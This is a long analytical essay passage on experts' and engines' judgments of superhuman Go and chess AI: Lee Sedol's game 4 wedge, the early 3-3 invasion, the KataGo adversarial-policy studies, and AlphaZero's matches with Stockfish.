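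Several professionals also concluded that the wedge did not work. Kim Myungwan found no good continuation for White after L10 during the American broadcast, and the Chinese 5-dan Zhang Dongyue found none in his own review. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9-dan, wrote that the move failed even with all of Black's weaknesses combined. One reviewer thought White could still gain about 10 points at the top and 15 on the right and keep the game fairly close. Some professionals also said the wedge might have worked if Lee had played G11 first.

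Uberdude, a strong amateur in the thread, had heard both Kim's doubts and Gu Li's praise. He wrongly inferred that the move worked against the best resistance, reasoning that Gu Li would surely not call it divine otherwise. Solomon, another strong amateur, later linked to video reviews by Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and noted that neither had looked at L10.

DeepMind's account fits this analysis. Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, gave a talk at a Dutch university in June 2016. As *AlphaGo* summarizes it, he said that the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now answer move 78 correctly and keep Black's advantage. The networks had rated the wedge very unlikely, so they did not guide the search to the right continuation. According to a post in the same thread, Hassabis said AlphaGo had given the wedge a probability of less than one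 in ten thousand. That is about the same as the figure reported for move 37. Move 37 was sound and the wedge was not, so a low probability does not show whether a move is good.

Another poster linked to a chart of thinking times showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on the reply, so the unexpected move apparently did not make it search longer. Hassabis tweeted that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. A longer search might not have helped, since the danger lay many moves ahead.

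In 2018 an amateur tested White's wedge at move 78 with Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine modeled on DeepMind's published methods, and described the results in *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*. Before the wedge, Leela Zero gave Black a winning probability of more than 80%. Its search of about five million playouts (simulated lines of play) never included the wedge. When the amateur put the wedge on the board, Leela Zero replied just as AlphaGo had, even after a million playouts. It played differently only at move 83. When it continued the game against itself from there, Black won.

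Leela Zero seems to have shared AlphaGo's blind spot, so its failure to consider the wedge is weak evidence about whether the wedge is good. Its win for Black is more interesting, because Black won even after the inferior reply at K10. That suggests AlphaGo could still have won after its mistake at move 79, though this was only one game by one early network.

The newer verdicts are clearer. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78, and Go Magic likewise says that by modern analysis the move should not work. Engines are least reliable in sharp fights like this one, but professionals had already found the refutation without engines in 2016, and KataGo's analysis matches theirs. Agreement between two such different methods is about the best evidence available for a position that nobody can solve exactly.

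So move 78 was not sound. Does that mean the masters were wrong to praise it?

Against correct play, no move can turn a lost position into a won one. If White was lost before move 78, every white move loses against the best replies, so the wedge didn't worsen the result. If the wedge had won by force, White must have been winning before he played it, and AlphaGo's mistake must have come earlier. Kirby, another poster in the thread, noticed this when he wished that the wedge had no refutation. Anyone who praises a move for turning a lost game around is praising it for something other than preserving the result under best play.

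Moves in a lost position differ in how likely the opponent is to answer them wrongly. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an opponent would find L10 nine times out of ten, and that quiet play from ten points behind wins one game in fifty. The wedge would then be five times as likely to win as quiet play, even though it "doesn't work". The Jerome Gambit differs from Lee's wedge because White gives up a good position for a trick.

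L10 was hard to find, though not for everyone, and a human opponent might well have gone wrong too. An Younggil said he had not seen it while watching the game, and the Korean broadcast did not cover it. Uberdude said his first instinct was an atari, from above and then from below.

It is less clear how much credit Lee should get for aiming at AlphaGo's weakness in particular. Solomon at first called the wedge "the strongest bluff", then decided this was disrespectful, because a trick player passes up better moves and Lee had none. In Kirby's translation, Lee says he had expected the position to be easier, could find no other move however hard he looked, and was puzzled by all the praise. It sounds as if he chose the best chance he could find, without knowing that the program would fail to answer it.

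It seems fair to call the move brilliant for that reason. A forum user compared it with a famous move by the nineteenth-century master Shusaku, which may not have been excellent in theory either but made the game too confusing for his opponent. Still, anyone who took "divine" to mean that the wedge worked would have been wrong about the position.

### Game 4, moves 87 to 101

After its evaluation fell at move 87, AlphaGo played a series of moves that looked terrible. apetresc described the sequence as a meltdown in which the program threw away most of its remaining possibilities on the board. Go Game Guru's David Ormerod thought moves 87 to 101 were typical mistakes of programs that use AlphaGo's kind of search.

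The commentators had already seen AlphaGo play several strange moves that turned out well. The news report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* describes them wondering whether the new ones were errors or unusual strategies that would pay off later. After three lost games, a professional who found one of AlphaGo's moves ugly had good reason to doubt his own judgment. But this time the moves were as bad as they looked. Hassabis confirmed from the program's data that it had gone wrong, Lee took the lead by move 92, and An Younggil identified Black's move 105 as the one that lost the game.

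The bottom rows of the invented table show why a program with AlphaGo's aim plays so differently once it is losing. A program that is behind should accept a worse average margin in return for more uncertainty. This is sensible if the complications are real, but not if the program relies on replies that no competent opponent would play. A threat with one obvious answer still seems to offer a small chance if the search gives some weight to the wrong answers. Against Lee that chance was practically zero, and AlphaGo could not get back the stones and threats it used up trying. This is the usual explanation for such collapses in programs of this type, and it fits Ormerod's description, though it does not explain each move individually.

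AlphaGo therefore chose move 167 in game 2 and these moves in game 4 by the same rule. It gave away points in both games, but in game 2 it was ahead and could spare them, while in game 4 it was falling behind and needed them. Someone who knew the rule and could count the score reliably could have told the moves apart, but knowing only that AlphaGo's odd moves tended to work out would not have been enough.

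AlphaGo's own evaluation was not a reliable guide to who was ahead. The value network's output was still about 70% when the program made its mistake at move 79, which makes a similar episode in game 5 difficult to judge. In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on all five games, written by Fan Hui with the help of Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They include the program's assessments made during play, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). In *Game 5*, Fan describes a fight on which the whole game seemed to depend. AlphaGo, now playing White, had several stones in the fight, and at move 58 it made an exchange that let them die.

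Fan wondered whether AlphaGo had blundered again, but the data showed that its winning probability had barely changed, unlike in game 4. He concluded that the choice was foolish if the aim was to find the best move, but that White was by no means behind and the dead stones still had some use. AlphaGo's estimate of its winning probability had passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% by move 144, and it won the game.

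Others judged it more harshly. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early in the game, and according to Go Game Guru's review, moves 48 to 58 gave Lee the lead. Redmond suspected that the program had missed a standard capturing sequence that human players learn as a pattern but that requires looking many moves ahead to calculate from scratch. Fan's commentary has the better data, but the reassuring number came from the same version of AlphaGo whose value network had not detected the danger two days before.

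Lee believed he had gained a great deal. Fan thinks this is why Lee played safe at move 79, when he would normally have pushed out into the center and fought. Fan says move 79 was perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the match.

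## Go moves that masters disliked: the early corner invasion and KataGo's surrounded groups

Some professionals had changed their minds about one AlphaGo move, move 37. Within a year, a stronger version of AlphaGo led them to reconsider the rule against invading the corner early, which teachers had long drilled into their pupils. A few years later, KataGo was far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but it turned out to have a weakness that amateurs could see.

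### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

Go players name a point near the corner by its distance from the two nearest edges. Many games begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, which helps build influence but leaves the corner open. The opponent can play on the 3-3 point, diagonally closer to the corner, and make a small group that is safe from capture. The invader gets the corner territory, and the owner of the 4-4 stone gets a wall facing the rest of the board.

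Teachers thought this was a terrible trade in the opening, when the board is almost empty and a wall is most useful. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that players considered the invasion only when the usual approaches to the 4-4 stone were unattractive, for instance because the opponent already had support on both sides. A writer for the American Go Association recalled that any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who invaded very early, and a teacher might have screamed.

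Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, the new version of AlphaGo played professionals online under the name Master and won all 60 games. It invaded a corner early in only two of them, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. Michael Redmond, quoted in the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), said that even two were shocking, because professionals considered it common knowledge that the move was bad.

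The results of those two games are almost no evidence for or against the invasion, since Master also won the other 58. Redmond had better evidence from 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, in which he counted about 40 early invasions. AlphaGo evidently rated the move highly, although its only opponent in those games was a copy of itself.

The masters' verdict on the full textbook sequence may well have been correct, but they wrongly applied it to the first stone, assuming the rest had to follow. The sequence ended with two exchanges along the edge that secured the invader's corner but also strengthened the opponent's wall. AlphaGo left them out. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, DeepMind's own account, that the corner is then slightly less secure, but the invader gives up only moderate influence and can still either escape along the side or finish the sequence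 later. Lin calls the two exchanges a blind spot, because everyone who had learned the sequence would have played them automatically. He also writes that players still thought the full sequence favored the wall by a wide margin.

Professionals soon took the idea further than Master had. Li Zhe, a Chinese 6-dan, argued that the invasion takes away the 4-4 stone's base, so the wall may become a target. He invaded at move 7 of an official game in April 2017 and broke up his opponent's position. Ke Jie then invaded in almost every official game and built up a winning streak. The streak ended in a game in which he didn't invade, though one game proves little. The American Go Association's writer later reported invasions as early as move 3 and plenty of them in any professional tournament. *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a post on the strategy blog resigning in sente, describes both professionals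 and amateurs studying and playing the move. These accounts come from people who follow the game, and none includes a count of how often players chose it.

Baker and Fan give two more examples of AlphaGo conceding a wall that most players would have refused to concede. In one game it placed six stones in a row along the second line for only four points of territory, although playing there leads only to defeat according to a Go proverb. It then wore away the opponent's influence from both ends and won. In a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword, it let the opponent build a powerful wall and then approached the wall as a possible target. Kim Jiseok tried that sequence in a tournament and won. DeepMind chose these games to show AlphaGo at its best, but they still suggest that the masters' mistake about the corner was part of a general habit of overvaluing walls.

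The old dislike of the early corner invasion was very probably mistaken, although nobody can prove that the invasion is sound. Top professionals had every reason to drop it if it lost them games, and they kept playing it.

### Professional play after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional play changed as a whole. The study used about 5.86 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo chose its own move in every position, and each human move scored 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowered the chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the human's gives 49%, the human's move scores 97.

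To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the collection contained. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a player who departs from earlier games sooner gets a higher score.

By KataGo's standards, the quality of masters' opening moves barely changed from 1950 to 2016, despite decades of professional study. The researchers had not expected this. Quality then rose sharply, and novelty jumped at about the same time.

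Their regression compares moves by the same player at the same stage of the game. After superhuman programs arrived, familiar moves improved by 0.60 percentage points on average and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones, but the gap shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who hasn't improved.

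Memorizing the engines' moves can't account for all of the players' improvement. About 40% of human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed those, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's choices improved as well.

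Shin and colleagues compare two periods and leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Their tests also can't remove a circularity, because they use KataGo as the standard and professionals have been training with KataGo and similar programs. If those programs shared a mistaken preference in the opening, players who picked it up would appear to have improved.

Professionals did start to play more like the programs. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large dataset of professional games, reports that after 2016 the share of moves matching an AI's preferred move rose steeply in the first 50 moves of a game and much less in later moves. It attributes the rise to imitation, which is harder once the opening is over.

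AlphaGo's effect looks less clear-cut in other long-term records. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) studies professional games from 1980 to 2026. It uses KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on one another, then combines these estimates into one number, called tension. When tension is high, a player can't settle one part of the board without affecting others.

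Tension in professional games changed little until 2007, started rising after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level, close to that of engines. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to professionals learning from AI. That is plausible for the peak, but the programs of 2008 were too weak to teach professionals much, so something else probably started the rise. Tension isn't a measure of quality, since beginners' games have more of it than games of random moves.

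Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 human games played since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in openings. However, the measure covers only the first two moves of a game. Nobody can invade under an opponent's corner stone before move 3, so the biggest change in opening theory could affect the figures only indirectly. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before superhuman programs existed. The programs therefore can't be the only reason professionals' openings have become more alike.

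### Taste learned from the engine

A professional who calls an early corner invasion natural today probably learned to like the move from KataGo or a related engine, so the professional's opinion and KataGo's high rating of the move are probably not independent evidence that it is good.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the master's independence matters. Suppose a move is as likely to be good as bad, an engine judges such moves correctly 95% of the time, and a master working alone does so 70% of the time. If the engine approves a move, the chance that it is bad is 1 in 20. If the master independently approves it too, the chance falls to about 1 in 45. If the master has simply learned to approve whatever the engine approves, the chance stays at 1 in 20, and a hundred more masters with the same training would not change it.

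Real masters fall somewhere in between. The tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals learned more than lists of moves from engines. This makes them better players but not independent of the engines, because a player who has absorbed an engine's way of judging positions can repeat its mistakes in positions the player never studied with it.

A Go teacher might see nothing odd in players learning their taste from engines, since people have always acquired good taste by learning from stronger players, and nobody dismisses a master's opinion because the master once had a teacher. Human taste wasn't especially independent before engines, either. Beheim reports that in 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. The move vanished from professional play shortly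 afterwards. Far more people probably shared the old consensus against the early corner invasion than had reached that opinion independently.

The teacher is right that professional judgment is now more reliable, so a spectator without an engine should trust a professional's view of an opening more today than in 2015. But testing whether human taste can recognize good machine play unaided requires verdicts from before professionals began learning from engines, such as the first reactions to move 37 and to Master's invasions. Chess has had the same problem since grandmasters began learning from AlphaZero's games.

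### KataGo's surrounded groups

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, called an adversary, that was trained purely to beat KataGo. It won without playing Go well, by capturing large surrounded groups that KataGo had wrongly treated as safe.

The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at that setting is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

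The adversary was very weak by normal standards. Amateurs beat it, and when the researchers put it on a public Go server, other people confirmed that novices could too. Yet by the Elo formula, its 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above every human. A single rating can't describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

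One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by adding positions of this type to the program's training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of that repair and two other defences. For one, they trained KataGo for nine rounds against successively newer adversaries. For the other, they built a new Go program around a different type of neural network, in case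 KataGo's type caused the weakness.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, repaired | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, repaired further | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
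| KataGo, May 2024, repaired further | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the adversaries differ in design and amount of training. The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, and each worked well against the adversaries it was designed for, but none held up against a newly trained one. Tseng and colleagues say that the variations that defeated the repaired programs look only slightly different to a human and are no harder to defend against.

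People who thought the adversary's moves were poor were right in the sense that a competent opponent could punish them. The moves won because KataGo did not punish them, much as AlphaGo failed to refute Lee Sedol's wedge. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's errors in handling its groups as ones a human would avoid. This judgement comes mostly from the researchers and their Go expert, not from a survey of players, but the novices' wins against the adversary support it.

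KataGo's evaluation gave no useful warning that it was about to lose. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often changed only one move before the capture. Anyone who used KataGo to check a worried spectator's opinion would have concluded that the spectator was wrong. Asking a second engine might not have helped, since Leela Zero and several other strong programs share the weakness. The program with the different type of network shares it too, which suggests that even agreement between engines of different design can mislead when they all learned through self-play.

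KataGo's trouble with surrounded groups is little reason to distrust its evaluation of move 37 or of an ordinary opening. Enthusiasts and professionals had been analyzing games with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the problem before, so the positions that expose it must be rare in normal play. Their rarity may also explain why the problem exists. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that only plays against itself gains little from exploring these positions, and so learns a way of judging groups that works nearly everywhere else.

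Masters objected to the early corner invasion because of a general belief about what a wall would be worth a hundred moves later. No human could calculate that, and teachers had passed the belief on to pupils with little testing. Whether a surrounded group can escape is a much more concrete question, and a player can often answer it by reading out the next few moves. A spectator who saw KataGo neglect such a group would have done better to play out the capture on a spare board than to trust the program's judgment, though that trust might have seemed reasonable after AlphaGo's slack-looking moves had proved harmless.

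## AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2017–2018: was the admired style the reason for the strength?

DeepMind took self-play from Go to chess with AlphaZero. In December 2017 it announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the engine most top players used to prepare for their games, without losing once. Grandmasters loved the games. Peter Heine Nielsen, an assistant to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, said in Klein's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and now felt he knew.

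Some admirers also thought that the style explained the result. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial in *Science*, Kasparov (2018) wrote that AlphaZero put active pieces ahead of material and preferred positions that looked risky to him. He argued that engines usually reflect their programmers' prejudices, but AlphaZero programs itself, so "its style reflects the truth." In his view, this superior understanding let it outclass an engine that calculated far more positions. Later engines make it possible to test this causal claim.

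### How the two programs chose their moves

Stockfish 8, the version in the 2017 match, still evaluated positions with a hand-written formula, a weighted sum of features such as material, piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. It searched about 70 million positions per second, on the assumption that each side would always choose the move with the best evaluation for itself.

AlphaZero started with only the rules. Its single neural network does the jobs of AlphaGo's two. It gives each move a probability and predicts the result as a number from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 positions per second and averaged the predictions within each branch of its search. The paper suggests that averaging makes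 the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas a search like Stockfish's carries the largest error up to the final decision.

The network learned from 44 million games against itself. After each game, training reduced the squared difference (z − v)² between the actual result z and the network's predicted result v, and brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Nothing in this procedure rewarded attacking play, and nobody programmed in the rule that a rook is worth more than a knight. If AlphaZero gave up material more readily than other engines, it did so because such moves had led to good results in its own games.

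### The two matches and the complaints about the first

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in 2018 by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a second, longer match. The Elo leads in the table come from the formula given at the start.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
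| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Corresponding Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions already searched | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's special processors (TPUs) | 4 | 4 |

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the first match dishonest. In interviews collected in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, he said that AlphaZero had basically used Google's supercomputer, while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. This exaggerated the difference in hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games but only four in the match, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads, more than most laptops can run.

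Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, had more specific complaints. He said Stockfish was designed to spend extra time on critical moves, which the fixed limit of one minute per move prevented. He also objected that DeepMind had used a year-old version with far too little memory and more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. Nakamura and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. Kaufman pointed out that AlphaZero had in effect built its own. Nakamura still thought AlphaZero would have won a fair match, though by a different margin.

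The second match corrected most of the conditions critics had objected to, and the critics turned out to be largely right. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. ChessBase reported a lead of 104 points, roughly the same as before, but the published wins and losses don't support that figure. AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, so the better conditions may not account for the whole drop.

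AlphaZero still won clearly. It also won shorter matches against a newer Stockfish from January 2018, against a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and from the openings used in the 2016 TCEC final. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when Stockfish had thirty times as long to think. The opening book helped Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games as White.

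The remaining complaint was that nobody outside DeepMind could repeat these results. In *Alphazero news* (duncan, jp and Guo, 2018), a thread on a forum for chess programmers, people asked DeepMind to release the program. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero but was speaking for himself, replied that the code was too closely tied to Google's own systems and that publishing the algorithm was what mattered to science. Independent programmers soon built a strong engine from the published description, which is good evidence that the method works, but all of AlphaZero's own results still come from DeepMind.

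### A rook for a knight

One of the most admired games from the first match shows what people meant by the style. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in the opening. It then placed both rooks deep in Black's half of the board and pushed its h-pawn to h6, next to Black's king. By move 46 it was two pawns behind, and Black's queen had retreated to the corner, h8.

AlphaZero then captured a knight with a rook, 47.Rxc5, and a pawn took the rook. The Spectator's *Game changer* (2019) explains that this removed Black's only useful active piece. Two moves later AlphaZero put its other rook on f6, blocking the queen's diagonal out of the corner. If the queen took this rook, White would capture it in return, and White's h-pawn covered every other square it could reach. White then advanced another pawn to support the rook. AlphaZero had given up two pawns and the difference between a rook and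 a knight, and in return had shut Black's queen out of play. Stockfish gradually ran out of harmless moves, gave up its queen for the rook at move 56 and resigned four moves later.

Black could have freed the queen at move 49 by moving the king from g8 to f8, which would have let the queen use g8. Stockfish instead put a rook on f8, which shut the queen in. In *AlphaZero*, another forum thread (Zulli and Spacious_Mind), Spacious_Mind reports giving the position to Stockfish 8 on a home computer. After 26 seconds it chose the king move, with White only 0.41 pawns ahead. It took five seconds to evaluate the rook move as leaving White 3.05 pawns ahead. He was amazed that Stockfish had played the rook move.

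His computer examined about 300 million positions before choosing the king move. The Stockfish in the match searched 70 million positions per second, so it would have examined that many in a little over four seconds, and it had a minute. Something seems to have gone wrong with its search, possibly because of the lack of memory that Romstad complained about, although one move isn't enough to establish that.

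Engines of the time gave different evaluations of the sacrifice. After almost an hour, Stockfish 8 rated 47.Rxc5 as one of 28 moves that all led to exact equality. MikeB, another poster in the thread, used a modified Stockfish 9, which chose the capture fairly quickly and after ten minutes put White at +1.61. At times it ranked a queen move first, with the capture a move later, which leads to the same position. The sacrifice was therefore probably sound and quite possibly best. But these engines were no stronger than AlphaZero, so their evaluations of its moves are less reliable than KataGo's evaluations of AlphaGo's moves. An evaluation by a current Stockfish would be stronger evidence.

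A move from another of the published games is better evidence of AlphaZero's judgment. AlphaZero played 21.Bg5, putting a bishop where a pawn could take it. After a short search, Stockfish 8 ranked the move seventh, about a quarter of a pawn behind its first choice. Spacious_Mind had read that Stockfish 8 took 45 hours on a four-core machine to rank it first. Louis Zulli ran a newer development version, which chose the move after well over two hours and 193 billion positions, with White about a pawn ahead. AlphaZero had one minute, enough for about five million positions, or roughly one forty-thousandth of the number in Zulli's test. Because an engine built on a different principle eventually chose the same move after that much calculation, AlphaZero's evaluation deserves real credit for finding it with so little search.

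### How people chose the games that everyone saw

DeepMind published ten of the hundred games from the first match, and AlphaZero won all ten. Ten games picked at random would on average have included about three wins and seven draws, and the chance of all ten being wins is about one in 1.3 million. DeepMind was open about the selection, calling them example games, but for a year they were the only games anyone outside the company could see. Michael Adams told Doggers that the two games he had seen looked really spectacular.

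The ten games also over-represented AlphaZero's wins with Black, since they included two of its only three in the whole match.

In December 2018 DeepMind released twenty games chosen by the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, ten from the normal starting position and ten from openings used at TCEC. According to ChessBase, Sadler picked the games he felt nobody should miss. DeepMind later made 210 games available. Its announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), doesn't explain how DeepMind selected them.

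The first ten published games showed that AlphaZero could win beautifully against a very strong engine. None of them were draws, though most games between the two were, so readers couldn't learn how AlphaZero usually played. They also couldn't tell whether the sacrifices caused the wins. If all ten games contained a long-term sacrifice, both rows of this invented table would be consistent with that and with the real total of 28 wins and 72 draws.

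| Invented case | Games with a sacrifice | Won | Games without one | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices rarely fail | 12 | 10 (83%) | 88 | 18 (20%) |
| Sacrifices hardly matter | 30 | 10 (33%) | 70 | 18 (26%) |

In the first case, the sacrifices appear to explain AlphaZero's success. In the second, AlphaZero often gave up material, usually drew when it did, and won about as often when it did not. Distinguishing the two cases would require counting the sacrifices in the 90 games that DeepMind withheld. Even that count would show only an association, since a player may sacrifice mostly in positions that are already good.

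People still drew broad lessons from individual wins. *A New Kind Of Chess!* ranks an AlphaZero win third among the best games of the 2010s and concludes from it that pawns are not important in this style of chess. A reader who applied this generally would lose many pawns, though it might help a timid student play less cautiously.

Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, had far better material for their book *Game Changer* (2019), having analyzed thousands of AlphaZero's games, according to Silver and colleagues. Sadler compared analyzing them to finding the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. He said AlphaZero swarmed its pieces around the enemy king, restricted its opponent's pieces, sacrificed material early for long-term gains, and played with a very human sense of purpose. Traditional engines, he said, could play aimlessly when a position offered nothing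 concrete to calculate.

This is probably an accurate description of how AlphaZero played. Sadler and Regan had seen many ordinary games, and Sadler is careful about what engines do in particular positions. But they depended on DeepMind for access, and the preface to *Game Changer* introduces AlphaZero as a powerful attacker that defeats engines with brilliant sacrifices, which is also how it appeared in the first ten games.

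Other facts about AlphaZero fit this picture less well. Its preferred opening in self-play changed during training, and ChessBase laments that it ended up with the Berlin Defense, a line grandmasters use when they want a solid game. Some of what looks like AlphaZero's character in the wins may also be due to Stockfish, which allowed attacks because it failed to see danger twenty moves away. Kasparov's pleasure should count for a little less than a neutral observer's, because he said he was glad to see a style so much like his own.

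### Testing the explanation on later engines

If this style made AlphaZero strong, engines without it should have trouble matching AlphaZero's strength. Leela Chess Zero, which enthusiasts built from DeepMind's published method, is the obvious engine to compare with Stockfish.

Leela, which used AlphaZero's method, beat Stockfish, which had a hand-written evaluation, in the final of TCEC's seventeenth season. But Leela won largely by slowly squeezing its opponent, while Stockfish was the attacker, almost the reverse of what AlphaZero's admirers would have predicted. Sadler summed up the match in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* as "STOCKFISH mates and LEELA grinds". The engines played each opening twice, once with each color. In the seven pairs where White won both games, Stockfish took an average of 62 moves to win, compared with 134 for Leela.

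Stockfish took the title back the next season, winning 53.5 to 46.5, as described earlier. It still had no neural network, so an engine of the old type could at least match one of the new type. It is harder to say whether it would also have beaten AlphaZero. Enthusiasts estimated in 2020 that Stockfish 11, also of the old type, was 166 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 8. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 had been 52. But Lai had warned in *Alphazero news* that a new version always gains more against its own predecessor than against other opponents. The estimate therefore overstates Stockfish's gain against AlphaZero, though even a much smaller gain could exceed AlphaZero's lead.

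Later in 2020 Stockfish's programmers replaced the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network and kept the fast search. Sadler reports in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the new version looked extremely impressive in his own test matches, and the enthusiasts estimated that it was stronger again by a clear margin.

AlphaZero combined a learned evaluation with a different kind of search from Stockfish's. A learned evaluation improved Stockfish even without that search, so Kasparov was right that better judgment of positions was an important source of strength. He went too far in treating the attacking style as a sign of that judgment, because accurate evaluation leads to a dull endgame when that is better than a sacrifice. A human who copied AlphaZero's sacrifices without its ability to evaluate the resulting positions would usually just lose material.

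A self-taught program's style also doesn't necessarily reflect the truth about the game. AlphaZero has no programmer's prejudices about chess, but self-play can introduce its own mistakes, as KataGo's errors with surrounded groups showed in Go. Kasparov allowed for this in the same editorial, writing that such systems would sometimes fail to detect exceptions to their rules.

### Stockfish and Leela in 2025

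Stockfish and Leela met again in the final of TCEC's twenty-eighth season, which was still under way in September 2025. One game would have fitted well into any collection of AlphaZero's best. Sadler (2025), in *Whole-board play!*, describes how Stockfish, playing White, made a small pawn move on move 14 that looked like a weak player's blunder and let Leela win a rook for a bishop. Stockfish had evidently calculated this and rated itself 1.54 pawns ahead, though its evaluation fell to 0.67 three moves later before rising again. Leela had lost the bishop that guarded the dark squares around its king. Stockfish broke through in the center and eventually won a queen endgame.

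This game does not show that Stockfish acquired AlphaZero's style along with its neural network, because Stockfish was already playing this sort of sacrifice before it had a learned evaluation. The game reminded Sadler of one from 2020, in which the older Stockfish, with its hand-written evaluation, gave up a rook for the same kind of bishop and then attacked the weakened king.

Leela still judges some positions better than Stockfish does. In an April 2025 game reported by The Spectator, Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has closed every way in. Humans can see fairly easily that White's queen and rooks have no entry point, but Stockfish failed to recognize this, and the engines drew after 132 moves. However, Stockfish 14 solved Plaskett's Puzzle, a famously difficult composed endgame, far more efficiently than Leela did. Calculating deeply and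 exactly is a different ability from recognizing a permanent barrier, and spectators usually mean neither when they talk about a beautiful attacking style.

### Asking the experts more systematically

The admiration for AlphaZero came from grandmasters who happened to be asked about whatever games DeepMind had published. Two projects used expert judgment more systematically.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, worked with DeepMind researchers to test nine small changes to the rules of chess, and they trained AlphaZero from scratch on each. One change removed castling, the move that brings the king to safety behind its pawns early in the game. The program's games could show whether a variant favored White or produced too many draws, and Kramnik assessed the kind of chess each variant led to and whether people might enjoy it.

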